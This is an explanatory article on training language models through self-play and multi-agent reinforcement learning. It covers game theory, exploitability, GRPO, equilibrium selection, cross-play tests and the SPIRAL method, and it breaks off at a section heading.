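# Training language models by self-play and multi-agent reinforcement learning

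## Games, best responses and reinforcement learning for language models

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Self-play is the special case in which an agent's opponents or partners are current or past copies of itself. Arthur Samuel used it for a checkers program in the 1950s, Gerald Tesauro for the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and DeepMind for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without records of human games. Since 2023 researchers have applied the idea to large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models now train by playing board and card games against themselves, negotiating over goods, bluffing in games with hidden roles and solving tasks in teams.

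Earlier work with small networks repeatedly ran into three problems. Training could settle on a bad or arbitrary equilibrium, produce a player that loses badly to an opponent trained to beat it, or teach agents to betray each other when both would have gained from cooperating. Unlike those networks, language models start with a great deal of knowledge about games and human norms, learned from text. Much of the research on the subject is about how far this knowledge protects them from these problems.

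### Games played in text

The usual formal model is the Markov game, which *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. At every turn the game is in some state, and each player chooses an action. The state and the actions determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the state is roughly the conversation so far, including the rules and any private information the model has. An action is a message, or a move written in an agreed format, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over replies.

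In Trust-and-Split, one of their games, two models divide some coins. Each holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much the coins are worth to it. The models take turns sending one message each, then both propose a split, and the proposals determine the payoffs. Both models see the hands and proposals before the next round, so if one lied about its hand, the other can detect the lie and respond to it in later rounds.

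Messages make the set of actions far larger than in a board game. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. Such an action space is open, meaning that no algorithm can list and check every option, which matters for measuring how well a model plays.

Games fall into three kinds according to how the players' rewards relate. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to cooperate. In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same payoff, and the difficulty is coordination. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write a mixed-motive player's payoff as α times a private payoff plus (1 − α) times a team payoff, so α = 0 gives a pure team.

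The most studied mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which two players who cooperate get −1 each and two who defect get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Whatever the other player does, a player scores one point more by defecting.

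### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is a policy that earns a player the most reward when the other players' policies are fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. Hao and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium by each player's deviation gain, which is the most the player could earn by switching policy while the others keep theirs, minus what the player earns now. At an equilibrium, every player's deviation gain is zero.

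In two-player zero-sum games there is a related measure for a single policy. Such a game has a value, the average result when both sides play an equilibrium. The exploitability of a policy π is how much a best-responding opponent gains beyond that value:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U_{\text{opp}}(\pi, \pi') - v_{\text{opp}}$$

Here $U_{\text{opp}}$ is the opponent's average payoff and $v_{\text{opp}}$ is the value of the game to the opponent.

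In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, and so averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a game. Always playing rock would average 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.3. A player who chooses each move a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent and has an exploitability of 0.

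The same lopsided player also breaks even against a copy of itself. So does any policy in a symmetric zero-sum game, however weak, so a self-play score cannot reveal exploitability. An average over a few opponents is not much more reliable, since this player comes out ahead against opponents who always play rock or always play scissors. With an open action space, researchers cannot compute the maximum in the formula, so they estimate it from below by training an exploiter, an agent trained only to beat one frozen policy.

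### From rewards to weights

Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to good results more likely and actions that led to bad results less likely. Policy-gradient methods do this directly on the network's weights, θ. With some simplification, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

$J$ is the average total reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of weight change that makes reply $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ sets the size and sign of the change. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is estimated by averaging over many games. (The full version also discounts later rewards.) With several learning agents, each can apply this rule to its own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. Researchers call this naive multi-agent learning, and it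 causes most of the problems described below.

The advantage is the outcome minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected outcome. Without a baseline, if two replies earned 10 and 11 points, training would strongly raise the probability of both, and it would take many samples to learn that one is better. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 leaves advantages of −0.5 and +0.5. The baseline reduces noise without changing the average update, as long as it does not depend on the reply.

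Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for language models, gets its baseline from a second network trained to predict rewards. That network is usually about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. The model answers the same question many times, 64 in the original experiments, and the group supplies its own baseline:

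$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives this same advantage. If one attempt in four succeeds, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, the success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. To keep the model from changing too sharply, GRPO clips how far one update can move a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Since the advantage only compares an answer with its peers, GRPO often needs more samples per prompt than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. For the same reason, a group in which every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, provides no signal.

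This is harder in games, because conversations diverge after the first exchange and no longer share a prompt on which to compare replies. Sampling a fresh group of replies at every turn would take too much compute. Piche and colleagues instead start several complete games from the same random seed, so that all of them have the same deal, and compare a player's return from a given turn onwards with the average return from that turn in the other games of the group. This takes less compute, but the comparison is rougher than in the single-question case, because by the fifth round the games may have reached very different positions. A sound reply in a game that was already going badly can still receive a negative advantage.

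Most academic work in this area also avoids retraining the whole model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, this reduces the trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 131,000. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. In self-play, each past version of the agent can be saved as a small adapter on the same frozen model, so Piche and colleagues could keep earlier versions as opponents with little extra storage.

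Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reported that training only LoRA adapters matches full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, so models with equal scores on a task may still differ in other respects. Neither result comes from multi-agent games in particular.

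### Two meanings of "self-play"

Some of the best-known work on "self-play" for language models involves no game between agents in the sense above. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed a method called SPIN. It starts from a model already fine-tuned on a set of prompts $x$ with reference answers $y$. The model writes its own answer $y'$ to each prompt. A new copy then trains to prefer the reference answers to its predecessor's, by minimizing

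$$\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y|x)} - \lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'|x)}\right), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$$

where $p_{\theta_t}$ is the predecessor, $p_\theta$ the new copy and λ a setting that controls the size of the change. The loss falls when the new copy has raised the probability of the reference answer by more than that of the old model's answer. Then the new copy takes over as the opponent and the cycle repeats.

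Chen and colleagues proved that, given a suitable λ, the process stops improving the model only when its distribution of answers matches that of the data. They acknowledge that this limits performance. In their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, but the gains shrank each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32 and then less. They describe the target answers as human, but the dataset, UltraChat, consists of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, so their model learned to match the writing of a stronger model.

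Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, describe SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, in which one player looks for a reward function that separates an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner adjusts its behaviour to score well on that reward. SPIN has no separate reward network and instead uses the ratio between the new model's probabilities and its predecessor's. Each round consists of one prompt and one reply. No player reads the other's message, conceals anything or retaliates, and the dataset fixes the target of training in advance. Their convergence guarantee covers the average of all the models produced during training, whereas people use the last one, a weakness that also matters for games between agents.

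Li and colleagues distinguish SPIN-type methods from preference-based self-play, such as SPPO, in which a judge compares pairs of the model's answers and there are no reference answers. Preference-based self-play is closer to a contest between copies of the model, but each copy still gives only one reply. In the games between agents that raise the three problems, the copies take turns and respond to each other, as in SPIRAL, where a language model plays multi-turn zero-sum games against itself.

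### Three problems known from small networks

Equilibrium selection is the question of which of a game's several equilibria a training run reaches. A single prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection, but the indefinitely repeated game has infinitely many. Always defecting is one, since the best reply to a player who always defects is to defect as well. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is another. A player who always defects against it gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, which is worse than a steady −1 for anyone patient enough. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 a round, while two constant defectors average −2, so reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee a good outcome. Which equilibrium a run reaches depends on the learning rule and the starting point. The choice can also be arbitrary, as with driving on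 the left or the right, and then agents from separate training runs may fail as partners even though each does well with its own copies.

Learners were exploitable in even simpler games. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on a repeated version in 50 runs. With exact gradients, the learners never settled on equilibrium play. They ended up with nearly deterministic strategies, which an opponent who has worked out the pattern can beat easily. Their average reward was still 0, the same as at equilibrium, but its standard deviation was 0.37, against 0.02 for learners that anticipated each other's updates. In larger games, agents can also become exploitable by forgetting. An agent that only plays its latest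 self may do well against recent versions and lose to older ones. Piche and colleagues trace this problem to DeepMind's 2019 work on StarCraft II, and keep old opponents to address it.

Learned defection has the longest record. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) studied agents that used Q-learning, which estimates the worth of each action from experience. Piche and colleagues cite it for the finding that small networks tend towards always defecting. Q-learners have not defected in every study, but Foerster and colleagues also found defection with policy gradients. Their naive learners averaged −1.98 a round over 50 runs of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, almost exactly the payoff of permanent mutual defection. They found it again in the Coin Game, in which two agents on a grid earn a point for any coin they pick up, but the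 other agent loses two points if the coin is its colour. Naive learners grabbed every coin they could reach, which leaves both with nothing on average. Each learner treats the other as fixed, and defecting earns more in every round against a fixed opponent that does not retaliate. Neither update accounts for the other player also learning, and soon defecting in response. Update rules that do account for this led to mutual cooperation in most runs of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with an average of −1.06.

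## What self-play converges to in each kind of game

In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play has a well-defined target. All equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, and a policy from any of them guarantees at least that expected payoff against every opponent. Most other games have several equilibria of different quality, so the choice of training game affects how much the result depends on the starting model, the learning rule and chance.

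### Two-player zero-sum games

Write $U(x, y)$ for player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses policy $x$ and player 2 uses policy $y$. Player 2 receives $-U(x, y)$. Suppose player 1 has to announce a policy and player 2 then picks the best response to it. Player 1 should choose the policy whose worst case is highest. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in a finite game where players can randomize, announcing first costs nothing:

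$$\max_x \min_y U(x,y) = \min_y \max_x U(x,y) = v$$

This is the minimax theorem, and $v$ is the value of the game. A policy that achieves the maximum on the left earns player 1 at least $v$ against any opponent.

Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. Suppose two training runs find different equilibria, $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$. Since $x$ is a best response to $y$, switching to $x'$ cannot help player 1, so $U(x', y) \le U(x, y)$. Since $y'$ is a best response to $x'$, switching to $y$ cannot help player 2, so $U(x', y') \le U(x', y)$. Therefore $U(x', y') \le U(x', y) \le U(x, y)$. Swapping the two equilibria in this argument gives $U(x, y) \le U(x', y')$, so all three payoffs are equal. The pair $(x', y)$ is also an equilibrium, because $x'$ guarantees player 1 at least $v$ and $y$ holds player 1 to at most $v$.

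It therefore does not matter which equilibrium a run finds, or whether the opponent comes from the same run. The guarantee covers only the worst case. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player averages 0 even against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every game. The guarantee also requires exactly two players. Adding a bystander whose payoff cancels the total of the other two turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game, so three-player zero-sum games can have any of the difficulties described below.

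### Cycling and averaging

The theorem says that a safe policy exists, but simple self-play may not settle on it. In matching pennies, let $a$ be the amount by which player 1's probability of heads exceeds one half, and $b$ the same for player 2. Player 1, who wins when the coins match, averages $4ab$. If both players follow their own gradient with step size $\eta$, each update is

$$a \leftarrow a + 4\eta b, \qquad b \leftarrow b - 4\eta a$$

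In matching pennies, player 1 moves towards whatever player 2 plays more often, and player 2 moves away from whatever player 1 plays more often. If $a$ and $b$ are the players' distances from 50% heads, the squared distance from equilibrium, $a^2 + b^2$, grows by a factor of $1 + 16\eta^2$ with every update. With very small steps, the pair circles the equilibrium. If player 1 starts at 80% heads and player 2 at 50%, player 1's probability of heads goes from 80% to 50% to 20% and back again. An opponent who always plays tails against the 80% policy wins an average of 0.6 per game. The final policy's exploitability therefore depends on when training stops. This is consistent with the nearly deterministic players that Foerster and colleagues ended up with.

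Over a full circle, however, both players' average is 50%, the equilibrium. This holds well beyond matching pennies. A player's regret is how much more the best single fixed policy would have earned over the whole run. Suppose each player's regret, averaged over all rounds, is at most $\epsilon$, and let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the averages of the policies they played. Then

$$\max_x U(x, \bar{y}) - \epsilon \;\le\; \text{average payoff during training} \;\le\; \min_y U(\bar{x}, y) + \epsilon$$

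The highest payoff anyone can get against $\bar{y}$ is therefore within $2\epsilon$ of the lowest payoff an opponent can hold $\bar{x}$ to, so the average strategies are close to equilibrium. The proof works because the average payoff during training measures both players' results.

To play the average policy of a language model's past versions, one can save the versions, draw one at random at the start of each game and play it to the end. Averaging their weights does not give the same policy. Another remedy, described below, adds a penalty that makes the latest policy itself converge. Convergence matters in practice for some proposals. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes making models honest by training them to debate each other, and the first of the four claims in its argument is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.

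### A stag hunt

Neither property holds in other games. Keeping left and keeping right are both equilibrium strategies for drivers, but two oncoming drivers who keep to different sides of the road crash. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that players can do arbitrarily badly together even though each plays an equilibrium strategy.

In the stag hunt, one equilibrium is better for both players than the other. Two players choose at the same time between hunting stag and hunting hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag, a player who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. The equilibria are both hunting stag and both hunting hare. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant, because both players get the most there, and the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, because hare is the better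 choice for a player with no idea what the other will do.

Averaging each player's policy over time fails in the stag hunt. If two players both hunt stag for the first half of a long run and hare for the second, each player's average policy is to hunt stag half the time. If they play these average policies independently, each earns 2.5 on average, which is less than in either half, and each could do better by always hunting hare.

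In a stag hunt where hunting stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, and hunting hare always earns 3, stag has the higher expected reward only if the partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time. When a model that hunts stag 60% of the time trains against its own copy, stag averages 2.4 and hare 3, so stag has a negative advantage and the update makes it less likely. Because the partner is the same model, it also hunts stag less often, which lowers the expected reward for stag further, and the policy converges to always hunting hare. A model that starts at 80% converges to always hunting stag, since stag then averages 3.2.

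The average reward starts at 2.64, dips to about 2.44 and then climbs to 3, so the reward curve looks like successful training even as the model settles on hare. Once every sampled game ends in hare, all the rewards are equal and GRPO has no signal to move the model back towards stag.

Training each copy on the sum of both players' rewards lowers the threshold for $q$ to 37.5%. Choosing stag also raises the partner's average payoff by $4q$, so stag is now the better choice when $8q > 3$. The 60% model would then move to the better equilibrium. This is possible only when the designer can replace individual rewards with a team reward.

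Risk aversion also affects which equilibrium learners reach. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained learners other than language models on a repeated stag hunt where hare has a payoff of 2. The least risk-averse learners reached the stag equilibrium, with a team return near 60, and the most risk-averse settled on hare, with a return near 20. When the researchers perturbed a partner's play, the stag hunters lost much of their return and the hare hunters lost hardly any. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that a similar switch occurs in large populations of simple learners. Noise also tends to favour the safe choice. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites older work by Kandori and colleagues in which persistent small shocks select the risk-dominant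 equilibrium in the long run.

Self-play can also converge to bad equilibria in other games. In bargaining, one side may take nearly everything, and in social dilemmas, all players may act greedily. One Diplomacy agent learned to play well only with copies of itself.

### The starting model and the reference policy

A pretrained language model's tendencies can put it on one side of a threshold before self-play training begins. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested independent copies of the same model in one-shot games with no communication. Without training on the games, several models coordinated better than the Nash baseline in most types of two-player game, but most models did worse than the baseline in team games with more players.

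Models' habits can also depend on details unrelated to payoffs. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to attend the same event but prefer different ones. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models in every combination. Eleven of the twelve pairings that played the game in one mode coordinated mostly or entirely on Opera, which the player in the first seat preferred, whichever model that was. Opera was also the first option listed, so the experiment does not show whether the seat or the order mattered. If self-play starts from such a habit, neither player has an incentive to change, because agreeing on Opera is already an equilibrium.

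The drift penalty in GRPO and similar algorithms also affects which equilibrium a run reaches. The reference policy is often the model as it was before training, as in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025). The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the stag hunt, if the reference hunts stag with probability $p_0$ and the partner with probability $q$, the best policy under the penalty hunts stag with a probability $p$ given by

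$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{4q - 3}{\beta}$$

In self-play, $q = p$. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference that hunts stag 60% of the time, the model settles at hunting stag about 10% of the time, so it still drifts to hare. Raising $\beta$ to 4 keeps it at about 55%, but the two copies then average a payoff of roughly 2.6, less than at either equilibrium. The penalty helps if the reference already hunts stag most of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference that hunts stag 90% of the time, the model settles at about 95%. When $\beta$ is very small, hunting stag almost always and hunting hare almost always are both stable, and the starting point determines which one the model reaches.

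*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested whether a designer can choose which equilibrium self-play reaches by setting the reference policy. It used zero-sum games small enough to solve exactly: Kuhn poker, four games given by payoff tables, and a game whose equilibria vary in two dimensions. Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting. At equilibrium, the first player can bluff with the jack at any rate from zero to one third, as long as the rest of the strategy fits, so this rate shows which equilibrium a run has reached.

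The algorithm belongs to the same family as the one behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at master level. Each player maximizes its payoff minus a penalty for distance from a reference policy, and the algorithm periodically resets the reference to the current policy. The penalty stops the cycling, so the latest policy converges. With a reference that chooses every action equally often, the runs ended close to the most random equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, the bluffing rate was 0.183, compared with an exact value of 0.201.

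Leal then set the starting reference to a chosen equilibrium and measured where training ended, using nine targets in each of the five main games and 20 random seeds. The average distance from the target was 0.007, and the median exploitability, the sum of the two players' possible gains, was 0.00005. The endpoint depended on the reference, not the starting policy. Runs that began at a bluffing rate of 0.05 with the reference at 0.30 ended at 0.30, and runs with the two values swapped ended at 0.05. When the reference was not an equilibrium, training ended roughly at the equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

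Steering between these equilibria doesn't change the result against a best response, because they are interchangeable. In Kuhn poker the first player's worst-case result was about −1/18 of a chip, the value of the game, at every bluffing rate Leal tried. The rate mattered only against fixed, flawed opponents, such as one who folds too often. In a stag hunt the equilibria have different payoffs, so the choice of reference could change each player's payoff by a point.

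The method also failed in some cases. In one game, the target was 0.32 but the method reached 0.186, which is an equilibrium but not the intended one. When the reference was fixed at a policy that was not an equilibrium, the final exploitability was 0.08 to 0.25. This result is the most relevant to language models, because a pretrained model is unlikely to be at an equilibrium and training often keeps it as a fixed reference. The evidence is indirect, though, because the games had 2 to 12 decision situations, the gradients were exact, and the largest networks had fewer than 800 parameters. Leal did not train a language model, but points out that language-model training uses the same kind of penalty.

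### The cross-play test

To find out whether separate runs reach compatible equilibria, researchers use cross-play:

1. Train the same model with the same method several times, changing only the random seed.
2. Pair every final policy with every other one and with its own copy. Play many games in each pairing, swap the seats, and average the two results.
3. Put the averages in a square payoff matrix. Its diagonal holds the scores with own copies, and the other cells hold the scores across runs.
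4. Subtract the average of the other cells from the average of the diagonal.

The Cat and Dog game that Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used makes a convenient example. Alice sees a cat or a dog and has to let Bob know which. She can switch a light on or leave it off for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The pair earns 10 if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong. Either player can also opt out for a small reward. Suppose four training runs all learn to use the light, and in runs 1 and 2 "on" means cat, while in runs 3 and 4 it means dog:

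| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Run 2** | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Run 3** | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Run 4** | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

Agents average 10 when they play with copies of themselves and −3.3 when they play with agents from other runs, a gap of 13.3. The blocks in the matrix show which runs share a convention. Without a prior agreement, it is better to remove the wall for a sure 5.

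A gap of zero does not prove that training went well, since four stag hunt runs that all ended on hare would score 3 everywhere in the matrix. In a zero-sum game, the test also gives little information about exploitability. Language model runs that start from the same pretrained model share its habits and may agree for that reason alone, so it is safer to include runs that start from different pretrained models.

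A gap also does not show what the convention is. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure conventions more directly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. They calculate how often plays would fail if hints had only their literal meaning, then subtract how often plays actually fail. The difference was 26 percentage points for human players. Among small networks, it was larger for those trained with more freedom to read meaning into hints, rising from 1.6 to 21.7 points.

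### Evidence on conventions

Most of the evidence on language models comes from models that were not trained on the game. Hayler and colleagues found that models from different developers scored well below the safe 5 in Cat and Dog. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat, so it did well when paired with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, the two models had opposite conventions, and each described its own as the natural one. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy. With that prompt, it switched the light on for either animal, which conveys nothing. Adding a written rule against arbitrary conventions to both prompts made the agents remove the wall consistently. Hayler and colleagues leave combining such principles with GRPO to future work.

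Playing Hanabi with unfamiliar partners seems to hurt language models less than it hurts small networks trained by self-play, which typically do far worse with strangers. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams mixing Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between the averages each model reached with its own copies, 14.9 points for Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for o4-mini. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

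Cross-play between separately trained language models is rare. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) paired models from independent fine-tuning runs on classic games. The models exchanged two rounds of messages before choosing, so they could agree on a convention during the game, which is easier than having already learned compatible conventions in separate training runs.

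Training can also teach a language model to form conventions during a conversation. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) does this without self-play. People who refer to the same thing repeatedly use shorter and more stable descriptions over time. Hua and colleagues searched 2,000 television scripts for examples of this and built about 21,000 pairs of preferred and rejected text. In some pairs, the preferred text is a shorter later mention and the rejected text repeats the long first one. In others, the preferred text is the full description because the thing has not come up before. Hua and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on these pairs.

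The models then played a game in which a speaker describes one of four household items to a listener, six times per item. Between the first and last round, messages from the trained Gemma model shrank by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and those from the trained Llama model by 14%, while the listener became more accurate. Untrained models often wrote longer messages as the game went on. Human speakers' messages shrank to 17.3 characters. The conventions stayed close to ordinary English because the training data came from human dialogue and no game reward pushed the models away from ordinary English.

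Game rewards can make agents' language drift away from human language, even when the agents were pretrained on text. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who pretrained agents to communicate in human language and then optimized them for a non-linguistic reward. The agents' language drifted substantially. According to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), such early results come from small recurrent networks. That paper also cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, whose developers reported poor readability and switching between English and Chinese.

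Small networks that learn a code from scratch show the problem more clearly. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), agents learned to send messages about the direction of a goal. A decoder fitted to one run's messages identified the direction 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common direction, but agents from other runs could not read the messages.

Separate runs do not always diverge. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving agents by self-play from five seeds, and they drove about as well with partners from other runs as with copies of themselves. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) trained Hanabi agents to imitate human games, then improved them with reinforcement learning regularized to keep their play close to the human style. These agents scored consistently across pairings despite having different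 architectures. The Hanabi result suggests that human play can give agents a common reference. The hope is that pretraining does the same for language models, but the Hanabi agents were far smaller and learned from Hanabi games rather than general text.

Another approach trains an agent to deal with partners that have different conventions. The usual method is to train a population by self-play and then train one agent against all of it. That agent learns to follow its partner, even when the partner would have switched to a better convention. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) addresses this with small recurrent networks. It computes the cross-play matrix of a population and groups policies that score similarly with the same partners, treating each group as a convention. It then trains partners that can adapt to some conventions but never all. The final agent trains against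 both fixed and adaptive partners, so its best strategy is to try a better convention first and give way if the partner does not follow.

In a repeated matching game where every convention had a different payoff, the final agents spent three to six steps trying to get a stubborn partner to switch conventions, while agents trained with most other methods gave in within one to three. Over five seeds, the final agents scored 52.6 on a normalized scale with adaptive partners, against 48.1 for the best alternative. In a simulated manufacturing task with two workers, the scores were 53.7 and 14.5. Sriraman and colleagues report a 0 to 5% loss in performance with fixed partners, but the loss was sometimes larger. In a version of the manufacturing task where only some conventions differed in payoff, their best agent scored 74.3 with fixed partners, against 81.3 for the best alternative.

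## Training one model against itself in zero-sum games

Agents learning a two-player zero-sum game don't need a shared convention, because all equilibria of such a game are interchangeable. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play simple zero-sum text games against themselves, mainly to find out whether this would improve their reasoning in mathematics and science. Most of the later methods described here modify their method, which is also called SPIRAL.

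### The SPIRAL training loop

SPIRAL uses three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade five kinds of resource that each values differently. One model, with one set of weights, plays both sides. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a game and sets up the starting position.
2. The player to move gets a prompt with its role, the current position and the earlier moves. It writes out its reasoning and then a move in a fixed format.
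3. The program extracts the move and updates the game. The opponent sees the move but not the reasoning.
4. The players alternate until the game ends. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. There is no reward before the end.
5. After 128 samples, the program updates the weights, and the new model plays both sides of the next games.

The update is the policy gradient, summed over both players' turns:

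$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{t \in T_p} A_{G,p}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p, G)\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the game, $p$ is the role (0 for the first player and 1 for the second), $T_p$ is the set of turns on which that player moves, and $y_t$ is the whole reply, including the reasoning. All of a player's replies in one game receive the same advantage, so after a loss, good moves become less likely along with the mistake that lost the game. Separating good moves from mistakes requires averaging over many games.

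Liu and colleagues clipped the size of each update but set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero. The model plays only against its latest version. Their method therefore includes neither a reference policy nor a store of past versions, the two remedies for cycling.

### Role baselines

In many games one role has an edge, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL handles this with role-conditioned advantage estimation, which keeps a separate running average of results for each game and role:

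$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha) R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

$R_p$ is the player's result and $\alpha$ is 0.95, so each new result moves the average by 5% of the difference. Suppose the first player averages +0.3 in some game and the second player −0.3. The advantages are then:

| Result | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Draw | −0.3 | +0.3 |
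| Loss | −1.3 | −0.7 |

With a separate baseline for each role, a win as the second player counts almost twice as much as a win as the first player, and a draw is a good result for the second player and a bad one for the first. Subtracting a single baseline for both roles would change nothing, because the players' results always add up to zero and so their average would stay at zero.

The baseline matters most in lopsided games. If there are no draws, a first player who averages +0.3 wins 65% of the time. The average squared advantage, a rough measure of how noisy the updates are, is 1 without a baseline and 0.91 with a baseline of 0.3. If the first player won 95% of games, the baseline would be 0.9 and the average squared advantage would fall to 0.19.

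SPIRAL's algorithm updates the baseline with the new result before subtracting the baseline from that result. The only effect is to shrink every advantage by 5%, because substituting the update into the advantage formula gives $A = \alpha (R_p - b_{\text{old}})$. The baseline in this expression, $b_{\text{old}}$, does not depend on the reply, as the rule for baselines requires.

### Losing the written reasoning

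When Liu and colleagues trained without role baselines, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until its replies contained little more than a move. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell from 35% to 12%. They give differing accounts of when this happened, from within 100 steps to after 200. With role baselines, replies stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and average accuracy on general reasoning benchmarks rose from 40% to 47%.

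They attribute the collapse to noisy updates. Without role baselines, the gradient's size spiked erratically, then dropped to nearly zero after step 200. A model in this state has trouble recovering because it almost always writes the same short reply. It rarely samples a reasoned reply that could win and become more likely, and raising a probability already close to 1 barely changes the weights.

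Noise may not be the whole explanation. In a SPIRAL run with role baselines, the first player won 42.7% of self-play games at the start and 62.4% after 400 steps. With win rates in this range, role baselines would remove at most about 6% of the noise, although individual games may have been more lopsided than the average. The reward also depends only on the moves, not directly on the reasoning, and in a game as small as Kuhn poker a model can probably play fairly well without writing anything first.

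### Results and fixed opponents

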